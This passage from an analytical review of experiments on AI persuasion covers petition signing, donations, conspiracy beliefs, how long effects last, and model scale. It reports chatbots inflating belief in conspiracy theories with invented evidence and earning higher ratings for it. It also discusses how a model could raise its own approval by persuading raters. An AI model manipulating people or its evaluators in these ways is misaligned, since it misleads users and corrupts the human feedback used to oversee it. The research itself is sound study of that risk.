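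The average effect also doesn't show how far a conversation moved any one person, because nobody can observe what that person would have thought without it. A shift of 10 points doesn't mean that someone has adopted a settled new belief. In the 2026 study, most of the effect had gone when the researchers asked again five to ten months later.

When someone chooses between two AI answers, the importance of a shift depends on how close the choice is. If a rater would fairly score one answer at 60 and another at 56, persuasive wording that adds 5 points to the weaker answer would make it win, and the record would show only that the rater preferred it. If the fair scores were 85 and 40, even a 10-point shift would not change the choice. The political experiments don't measure how many points an answer can add to its own score, but they do make a few points look like a modest assumption.

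### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested in 2026 whether AI can get people to act, which is different from changing what they say about a policy. The study involved 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

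Participants who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition than the control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. They also gave about 8 pence more on average to the organization behind the petition. They clicked 2.3 more times in a dull task where they could raise more for the organization by clicking a screen up to 100 times. The difference in clicks was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

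How much an AI system changed support for a petition was a poor guide to how much it increased signing. The first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuader, combining five models with three kinds of conversation. Across these, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Filling a conversation with information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for winning signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine all the techniques.

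A moderate relationship could easily go undetected with eight or even 15 data points, especially as the strategies differed little in how many signatures they won. The correlation also compares versions of the AI rather than people, so it doesn't show that individuals act without regard to their opinions. The researchers offer a more convincing explanation. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. To win those signatures, the AI only had to get people to act on a view they already held.

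This matters for feedback because giving a rating is a small action. A system could raise its approval by getting satisfied users to click a thumbs-up button they would otherwise have ignored, and a survey of those users' opinions would show no change.

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues used a harder test, which was whether AI could persuade people to give away money. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a text conversation with a canvasser or the AI, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, while the AI raised it by 21 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those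 who gave also gave more.

The canvassers had the advantage of a familiar cause but had to persuade people by typing. The sums were also tiny and came from a bonus participants had just received. Still, the experiment compared AI with trained professionals on an action that cost people money, and the AI did far better.

### Have these results refuted the prediction about self-interest?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would do much better than trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests. Most of the studies in which AI outperformed debaters or canvassers measured opinions rather than actions, so they don't settle that prediction. The petition experiments give reason not to treat a change in opinion as evidence of a change in action.

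Signing a petition that one already supports is not against one's interests. The donation experiment comes closest, since people gave up money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already set aside that kind of test. Giving part of a £1 bonus to a good cause is very different from being persuaded to make a ruinous investment. These results therefore do not refute the prediction as they worded it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for their claim, that humans already persuade about as well as anything could, has held up less well. In text conversations about policy, there was plenty of room to improve on human persuasion. The AI was more persuasive than even world-class debaters who had time to prepare, large prizes and a coach. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the AI won by writing faster rather than by arguing better, and the tie at human speed supports them. But an AI system can use its speed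 in any conversation, and people are just as persuaded when speed is the reason.

They could also point out that nobody has yet tested the teams with software tools that they had singled out. The debaters and canvassers worked alone, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so no one could insert prepared text. A team with a good library of arguments might close some of the gap. An experiment could refute the prediction only if it compared AI with such a team and asked people for something they would be sorry to lose. Hackenburg and colleagues list large or recurring donations among the outcomes that still need study.

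## How far can AI raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories?

Chatbots had their largest political effects on questions where people had heard few of the arguments. Conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful plotters, are a harder test of persuasion. Believers often know their subject well enough to outargue skeptics, and they can treat any evidence against the theory as part of the plot. Many psychologists have also thought that people hold these beliefs to satisfy a need for certainty or control, and so keep them regardless of the facts.

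Short conversations with a chatbot have lowered believers' confidence in a conspiracy theory by about 7 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. Chatbots told to argue for a theory have raised belief by about 12 points or more among people who were unsure.

### Talking believers out of a theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier debunking attempts had been too general. Two people may believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may not address either person's reasons. A language model can respond to the reasons each person gives.

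In the first of their two main experiments, American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized each description in one sentence. Each participant then rated their summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain. The researchers excluded anyone who had not described a conspiracy theory or had rated the summary below 50.

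Sixty percent of the remaining participants, chosen at random, then discussed their theory with the model. The model received each person's explanation and rating, and instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The control group talked to it about a neutral subject, such as firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated the same sentence again.

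In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, which had more participants and a slightly different design, the difference was 12.3 points. In both experiments, those who discussed their theory lost about 20 percent of their initial belief, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64. Most still leaned toward their theory afterward, but in the first experiment 27.4 percent ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group.

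The effect was smaller among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, at about 6 points.

Costello and colleagues contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. At two months, average belief was within 0.03 points of its level right after the conversation, with a margin of error of a little over 2 points either way. The people who didn't return may have been the ones who had gone back to their old view, but the estimated effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that they all had. This contradicts the premise that persuasion soon fades, at least for this kind of belief. The researchers suggest that the change lasted because people had thought the evidence through.

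The conversations also affected beliefs that the model had never mentioned. Participants had rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories at the start, and their average belief in these fell by 3 points, while it rose slightly in the control group. Two months later, average belief among those who had the conversations was still 2.5 points below its starting level. The shift is small, but it is the type that *lasting evaluator change* requires, because one conversation altered people's later judgments of other claims. In this case, the change made their beliefs more accurate.

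### Problems with the published data

In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers of problems with it. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the analysis had not screened participants as the article described, and a coding error had added spliced rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported the problems to the journal and said that a corrected analysis gave results of about the same size. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

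The researchers released corrected data in September 2026, in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The samples are now 748 and 1,346 people, but the conclusions are still that belief fell by about 20 percent and that the effect remained after two months. The more exact figures above come from the original analysis.

### Which ingredient does the work

The conversations combined facts, a polite tone and a machine that many people might consider neutral, and any of these could have lowered belief. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. Belief still fell when the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds or asked them to debate the AI, and when the AI gave short answers or offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared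 only when the AI had to persuade people without counterevidence.

Appeals to a person's values seem to add little. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Conversations tailored to people's values lowered their belief no more than those tailored to the information they cited.

If AI lowers belief in conspiracy theories mainly by presenting facts, it should be less effective when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with the AI lowered belief by about 7 points in both cases, roughly half the effect on older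 theories. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking people what would change their minds.

Some participants read a list of the facts known so far instead of talking with the AI. The conversation lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list did, so it probably helped that the AI could respond to each person's reasons.

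Experiments have had mixed results on whether it matters who people think they are talking to. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that telling some of its 955 participants that the AI was an expert made no difference. But *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference for theories about COVID-19. A chatbot presented as an AI lowered belief by 7.9 points compared with a control group, and the same chatbot presented as a human lowered it by 13.8.

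People in the COVID-19 study considered the supposed human more neutral. The researchers excluded 87 participants who doubted that they were talking to a human, which makes the comparison less clean, although those participants resembled the others in most respects. Evaluators know that they are judging an AI's work, so the smaller figure is the better guide for them. It is still a substantial effect for one conversation.

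### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Antisemitic theories are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice, so one might expect facts to have little effect on belief in them. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, and a control group talked to it about working from home. A third group read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

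The conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the control group, close to the results for theories about assassinations and aliens, and by 9.3 points compared with the warning. The second comparison helps to answer the objection that participants were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear, because the warning made it equally clear which answer the researchers would approve of, but it contained no arguments and changed belief far less.

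Participants' general view of Jews did not change on average, but it improved by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale among the 266 people who began with an unfavorable view. The conversation was less effective for people who believed the most antisemitic theories, whereas in the study of election fraud the strongest believers changed their views the most.

About five weeks later, 896 people answered the questions again. Average belief among people who had talked to Claude about their theory had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 after it, and had since risen only to 70.3, so they kept about 80 percent of their original drop. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49 percent of the initial effect remained. Their estimate is lower mainly because it compares the two groups, and belief in the control group had also fallen by then.

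### Talking people into a theory

How reassuring these results are depends on whether AI persuades people only because it is right. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims that the model made in the 2024 study and rated 127 of them true. The model did not significantly reduce belief among participants who named conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's mind-control program MK Ultra, but there were too few of these people to show much. The researchers left open whether an AI could promote false theories just as well.

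*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Fact-checking software classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

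The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o. One participant in it was unsure whether the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behavior, and went from 49 to 99 in confidence after talking to the model.

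The table shows how many points average belief changed in each direction.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

There was no control group, because in earlier studies people who discussed something unrelated hardly changed their belief.

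Arguments against a conspiracy theory produced large changes in belief more often than arguments for one, a difference that averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. More people abandoned a theory outright than became convinced of one.

Participants in the 2024 study believed their conspiracy theory, while those in the 2026 study were undecided, so the two results can't be compared directly. The 2026 study doesn't show that an AI could make a firm skeptic believe in chemtrails. But evaluators who judge answers on unfamiliar subjects resemble the undecided participants.

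Mercier's view that good arguments persuade people fits how believers responded to evidence, but it also requires that people can tell good arguments from bad ones. Costello and colleagues argue that people could not check claims during these conversations, so they responded to ones that looked like facts.

### The misleading chatbot earned better ratings

In the first experiment, people who talked to a chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 among people whose chatbot argued against one. They also rated their chatbot as more informative and more cooperative, and no more biased. Their trust in AI in general rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 in the other group.

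These ratings are much like the ones developers collect to train chatbots. A model optimized for them would have been pushed slightly toward the false side of the argument. Participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so they may have favored the chatbot that argued for the theory because it agreed with their hunch, while the other one challenged it. Even if so, the ratings would be no safer to train on. The gap in trust was small, though, and in the second experiment it was no longer statistically significant.

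### Instructions to tell the truth

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for conspiracy theories, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from about 23 percent to 6 percent, and it raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. It remained about as effective at arguing against the theories. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not try to, and often argued against the theory instead.

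The instruction did not remove the effect, because a chatbot can mislead with accurate statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out their context. An evaluator could confirm every factual claim in such an answer and still approve a false conclusion.

Making more false claims did not guarantee more persuasion either. When promoting conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro did so 89 percent of the time, yet Claude raised belief more.

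The researchers tested GPT-5.2 alongside the three newer models in the table. It mostly ignored the request to promote conspiracy theories and argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Training can therefore favor truth where human judgment didn't reliably do so in these experiments. But if developers train a model to be truthful by having people rate its answers, they depend on the same judgment that the other chatbots misled.

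### Correction still worked

For ethical reasons, everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting a theory received a correction before leaving. They read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a second AI that had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points during the correction and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first chat. The participant who had become almost certain about chemtrails ended with a belief score of 10.

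This is good evidence for the optimistic argument's claim that people can recover. Participants did not hold on to a belief they had just acquired, even though they had rated its source highly. But they recovered because someone told them they had been misled and showed them where, and an evaluator who approves a misleading answer usually gets no such notice. Because the correction came within minutes, the study also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it. The two-month persistence in the 2024 study is a reason not to assume they would have faded quickly.

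### What people would say in public

Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it, but nobody posted anything. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favor of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory had much weaker effects. Claude and Grok each increased willingness to post in favor by about 9 points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini produced no significant change.

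Private belief had moved about equally far in both directions, so people were more careful about what they would say publicly than about what they believed. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about damaging their reputation by spreading something false. Raters seldom have a reputation at stake, so their choices probably reflect private belief more than public caution. Evaluators might be more careful if they had to sign their judgments and defend them to colleagues, but the experiment did not test this.

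## How much of the effect is left after weeks or months?

Conversations with a chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months, but their effect on political opinions fades sooner. About a month after people talk to an AI, between a quarter and a little over half of the average shift in their opinion of a policy or candidate remains. After ten months, about a seventh remains. Warmer feelings toward the other party can mostly disappear within a week.

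Political persuasion does fade, but some of the effect remains after the early decline. Even a small remaining effect could matter if it builds up in someone who repeatedly reads an AI system's output.

### Six follow-up studies

In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed people who had talked with GPT-4o about British policy. The conversations had moved opinions about 10 points, 41 percent further than a written message from the same model. A month later, 36 percent of the effect remained in the first round of conversations, which covered ten issues, and 42 percent remained in the second, which covered a much broader set. The early and late figures include only people who answered both surveys.

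In the earlier study by Kalla's team, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), an older Claude model did no better than human messages. The study measured support for giving undocumented immigrants lower college tuition and other benefits. Some of its 5,198 participants discussed tuition with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher talking about undocumented students who could not afford college. At a follow-up five weeks later, 57 percent of the chatbot's effect remained, about the same as the video's 56 percent.

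The effect on feelings about political opponents faded much faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats chatted for five minutes with a bot playing a typical Republican, while a control group argued with a bot about whether cats or dogs are better. The first group then rated Republicans 9.75 points more warmly than the control group, but a week later the difference was 1.03 points, which could be due to chance.

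Many of these Democrats rated Republicans at or near zero, so the average was a poor summary. The researchers therefore also ranked participants by warmth and compared the ranks. By that measure, about 21 percent of the effect survived the week, which was unlikely to be due to chance. The surviving effect came mainly from the most extreme partisans, although the planned test for a difference between more and less extreme partisans did not confirm this.

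In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot pose as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and agree or disagree with them on an issue they had chosen. The comparison group's chatbot posed as a member of their own party and agreed with them. Compared with that group, people whose chatbot posed as an opponent who agreed with them placed the other party 11.3 points closer to their own view, but this effect was gone when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later. The only effect in the study that lasted was among people whose chatbot posed as a fellow partisan who disagreed with them. They placed their own party 5.4 points further from their own view at first, and 3.9 points further at the follow-up.

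The longest follow-up comes from the experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all the participants, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations.

The table gives effects in points, with those of Chen and colleagues converted from a five-point scale to a 100-point one.

| Study | Topic | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention share | Did not return |
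|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth toward Republicans | 1 week | 9.8 | 1.0 | 11% (21% by rank) | 16% |
| Kim and colleagues | Perceived distance from own party | At least 4 weeks | 5.4 | 3.9 | 73% | 18% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | British policies | 1 month | About 10 | About 4 | 36–42% | Not in main article |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump | Over 1 month | 2.9 | About 0.8 | 26% (34% by another method) | 16% |
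| Chen and colleagues | Benefits for immigrants | 5 weeks | 9.1 | 5.2 | 57% | 34% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI | British policies | Median 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% | 31% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), humans | British policies | Median 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% | 31% |

The row for Kim and colleagues shows the one effect that survived, so its 73 percent is not typical of their study.

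After ten months, the AI's remaining effect was small but distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI therefore kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect it to keep a smaller share, because long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions formed with less scrutiny tend to last less well.

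The researchers also repeated the donation test about four and a half months after the original conversations. Participants received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (plausible range −2.2 to 5.0). The top of that range is about a third of the original lead, so the result doesn't show that the effect on giving fades faster than the effect on opinions.

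### Why the election study has two answers

Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the effect on Americans' choice between Harris and Trump persisted. Their main figure, 34 percent, comes from using each person's change in preference right after the conversation to predict that person's change more than a month later, not from comparing the two groups of voters. The coefficient was 0.34, where 1 would mean that people kept the whole change and 0 that the early change was unrelated to the later one.

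A direct comparison of the groups suggests that 26 percent of the initial 2.9-point effect remained, or less than a point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Detecting an effect that small takes a very large study. The researchers defend their preferred method with simulations in which direct comparison missed a real remaining effect in 42 percent of the scenarios.

The preferred method has a weakness, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge in general terms. They randomly assigned people to chatbots, but they could not randomize how far each person moved. Some people may have changed their rating just because they had spent several minutes thinking about the election, and the 34 percent would include any such change that lasted.

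Vargiu and Nai cite the one-third figure against the suspicion that the first shifts were volatile and didn't matter. The figure does show that people's new ratings were more than random noise, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbots were still influencing people a month later.

The 3.1-point gap in intentions to vote for Harris was still 3.0 points at the follow-up, while the corresponding gap for Trump fell from 2.2 points to almost nothing. There is no obvious reason why only one chatbot's influence should last, so the difference probably reflects imprecise measurement at the follow-up.

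### One rate of fading does not fit

The simplest model of fading is that people lose the same share of what is left every month. If they kept 40 percent each month, close to the 2025 result for British policies, the share left after ten months would be

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or about 0.01 percent.

If 40 percent of the effect remained after each month, a 12.9-point effect would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point by the follow-up. The 2026 study instead found that 14 percent, or 1.9 points, remained. Even the bottom of the plausible range, 0.4 points, is about 3 percent of the original effect. Some participants answered after only five months, but the constant rate would leave just 1 percent by then.

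A slower constant rate of decay would not fit both measurements. To have 14 percent of the effect left after ten months, people would need to keep about 82 percent of it from each month to the next, which is twice what the researchers measured after one month.

The two results fit together if part of the effect fades fast and a small part stays. Suppose that 14 percent of the effect is permanent, and that people keep 30 percent of the rest each month. The share left after *m* months is then

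0.14 + 0.86 × 0.3ᵐ.

This gives 40 percent of the effect remaining after one month and 14 percent after ten months. It also resembles Hill and colleagues' account of campaign advertising, in which some people keep a running judgment that outlasts their memory of the message.

Two measurements can't show that the remainder is permanent. They would fit equally well if the effect kept fading ever more slowly, which could leave about 6 percent after five years instead of 14. An average also can't show whether everyone keeps a little of the effect or a few people keep all of it. This difference matters for an AI system's evaluators because a few permanently changed raters could be easier to identify and replace than a whole group that had shifted slightly.

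The curve also fails to predict results outside the two studies that produced it. It predicts that 79 percent of an effect should remain after a week, but Lira Luttges and colleagues found 11 or 21 percent. It predicts 36 percent after five weeks, but Chen and colleagues found 57 percent. The studies differ in topic, country, AI model, length of conversation and the question participants were asked, so the rows of the table don't show a single effect fading over time. Even the two British studies used different models and partly different policies, although they share a method and several researchers. The comparison rules out a single constant rate for all of these effects, but it doesn't give a general formula for how AI persuasion fades.

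### Why some changes last longer

Persuasion has persisted best in the conspiracy experiments, and Costello and colleagues suggested that it lasted because people had thought the evidence through. But facts and evidence also made the political chatbots persuasive, and most of their effect faded, so something else must contribute to the difference.

Conspiracy theories may often depend on a few specific claims, so if a chatbot shows that those claims are false, the belief has little left to support it. A preference for a party or a policy also rests on values, friends and habits, which a ten-minute conversation doesn't change.

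People's surroundings may also affect how long persuasion lasts. Someone who dislikes the other party will probably see new reasons to dislike it in the news every day, which is why Lira Luttges and colleagues expected their effect to fade. Someone who has stopped believing that the moon landing was fake may not hear the theory again for months. If surroundings bring people back to their old views, that return depends on hearing the other side of the argument.

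Part of the contrast may also come from how researchers calculate persistence. In the study of antisemitic theories, the share of the effect that remained was about 80 percent without a comparison to the control group and 49 percent with one.

In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis, Sheen (2025) had GPT-3.5 argue about free trade and legal markets for kidneys. Most of the changes in opinion remained after a week. At seven weeks, only the arguments told as stories still had an effect, although the change across all participants was still measurable at eighteen weeks. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their minds more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. That fits the idea that people keep a running judgment, since they can retain a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it. The vivid memories may not have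 caused the change, because being persuaded might itself make a conversation more memorable.

Conversations with AI can also have lasting effects on attitudes and moral judgments, not only on factual beliefs. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 people, the effect of talking with an AI on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong, was the same after two weeks as at first. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a persuasive chatbot changed people's moral judgments more than a neutral one did. The gap grew slightly over two weeks, from 0.107 to 0.128 on an index of proportional change, but only about 50 people took part, so the increase may be due to chance. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether either effect will fade as the political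 ones did.

These results are more relevant to evaluators than the results on candidate preferences. Rating an answer requires a standard of judgment, and a person's readiness to doubt themselves is closer to such a standard than their opinion of Donald Trump is.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, the largest effect vanished within weeks, and the only one that lasted kept most of its size. Both were changes in where people thought a party stood, which is a reason to doubt any simple rule about which effects last.

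### People who leave, and people who want to please

Between 16 and 34 percent of participants did not return for the follow-ups for which the table reports dropout. They may have been less interested in the subject than those who returned, or more likely to have gone back to their old view.

Lin and colleagues tested how much dropout could matter by assuming that everyone who failed to return had fully reverted to their original view. This lowered the share of the effect that remained from 34 to 25 percent. A rough version of the same test multiplies the share of the effect that remained in a study by the share of participants who returned. It lowers the figure for Chen and colleagues from 57 to about 37 percent, and the ten-month figure from 14 to about 10 percent. Dropout could therefore account for a good part of the effect that seems to remain, though it would not by itself reduce these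 estimates to zero.

A worse problem arises if the conversation itself affects who comes back. If people who resented a chatbot's arguments refused the second survey, the remaining participants would look more persuaded than the whole group was. Lira Luttges and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found no sign that return rates differed between their experimental groups. Hackenburg and colleagues found no difference in return rates between people who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human, and the AI remained more persuasive after they corrected for dropout. They had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance, but analyzed it with the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments.

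Participants may also give the answer they think researchers want. After ten minutes of hearing arguments for a policy, they can easily guess what the study is about and may raise their rating out of politeness. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain an effect still present after five to ten months. Their argument is persuasive for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't show that all of the original 12.9 points came from sincere answers.

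If part of the immediate effect is politeness that later fades, the retention share will understate how much of the real persuasion lasts. Suppose an immediate effect of 10 points consists of 6 points of real persuasion and 4 of politeness, and 3 points remain a month later, all of them real. The measured retention share is 30 percent, but people have kept half of the real change.

Conversely, people who remember their earlier rating may repeat it to appear consistent, which would make an effect seem more durable than it is. This is more likely after a week than after ten months.

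Kim and colleagues reduced both problems by presenting their second survey as an unrelated study, which gave participants less reason to please the researchers or to match their earlier answers. In that survey, nearly all the effects had disappeared. The effects may have faded, or some of them may have been politeness from the start. To tell these apart, researchers could give some participants the disguised survey on the day of the conversation.

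### What repeated exposure could add up to

All six studies measured how much of the effect remained after a brief encounter, usually a single conversation. Evaluators and regular users interact with the same system many times, and each new exposure can come before the effect of the last one has worn off.

A simple calculation shows what this could do. Let each exposure add *d* points, and let a share *r* of the accumulated effect survive until the next exposure. The effect is *d* after the first exposure and *d* + *rd* after the second. After *n* exposures it is

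d × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

As exposures continue, rⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches d / (1 − r).

If a monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40 percent of the effect remains by the next one, the total effect is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it levels off at about 16.7. At that stage, it falls to about 6.7 just before each new conversation. Someone who talks to the system every month would therefore never return to their original opinion, even though most of each conversation's effect fades within a month.

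In this version the total has a ceiling, which is reassuring, but only if everything fades at the same rate, and the comparison between one month and ten months suggests otherwise. With the two-part curve, each conversation would add 1.4 points that are permanent and 8.6 points that fade. The fading part would level off at about 12.3 points, while the permanent part, which looks negligible after one conversation, would keep growing. After twelve monthly conversations, the total would be about 29 points, more than half of it permanent.

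Both calculations assume that exposures add up, so that the twelfth conversation moves a person as far as the first. This probably overstates the total effect. A persuader eventually runs out of arguments that the person hasn't heard, and someone who already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can't move up another 10 points. People may also grow tired or suspicious of a persuader, and they hear from other sources between exposures. The formula gives absurd answers when exposures are close together. If 90 percent of the effect survived from one exposure to the next, as it might with daily exposure, repeated 10-point effects would approach a total of 100 points, the whole scale.

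Repetition could also make each exposure more effective, if people come to trust a system that has often helped them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work, as do Lira Luttges and colleagues. Researchers can start to study it with *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset that follows 770 Italian adults through four rounds of conversations with AI.

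## What makes an AI system more persuasive: size, training or instructions?

The effects described so far came from particular models following particular instructions. If persuasiveness rises quickly as models improve, shifts of 10 or 15 points are of little use for predicting how persuasive the systems that people evaluate in a few years will be. Experiments suggest that making a model larger makes it only a little more persuasive. Training and instructions can increase persuasiveness more, partly by getting the model to make more factual claims, but those claims often become less accurate.

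### Larger models writing single messages

Developers have improved language models partly by giving them more *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models to test whether larger ones also write more persuasive political messages. Twenty-two were openly available models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave these 22 the same brief training in following instructions, so that differences in training would not obscure the effect of size. The other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial models in early 2024.

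Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten policy questions. Then 25,982 Americans each read a message from a model, a message from a person, or nothing, and gave their opinion on one of the questions.

A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters added 1.26 points, so a model ten times larger gained

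1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points.

By this formula, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds as much persuasiveness as going from 70 to 700 billion, although the second step takes ten times as many new parameters.

Even this looks too high for the largest models. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. A curve that levels off sooner fits the data slightly better and implies that going from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters would add less than 1 point. Another curve fits only a little worse, but it implies that much larger models could gain as much as 5 points. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which curve one extends beyond the data.

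The smallest models often failed because they wrote garbled text, strayed from the subject or argued for the wrong side. Once the researchers adjusted for such failures, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The two commercial models already had perfect scores on these basics, so they could gain nothing more by improving them. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and they treat the explanation as tentative. A 200-word message also gives a model no chance to answer an objection.

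### The *Levers* experiments

The 2025 *Levers* study, which also supplied the one-month follow-up on British policies, tested conversations as well as single messages, and training specifically for persuasion. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in Britain, some of whom took part more than once. Participants talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it received information about the person, to estimate the effect of each.

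The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the persuasive effect. *Post-training* is any training after a model's initial learning from text.

| Change | Effect before | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training by the developer (GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024) | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
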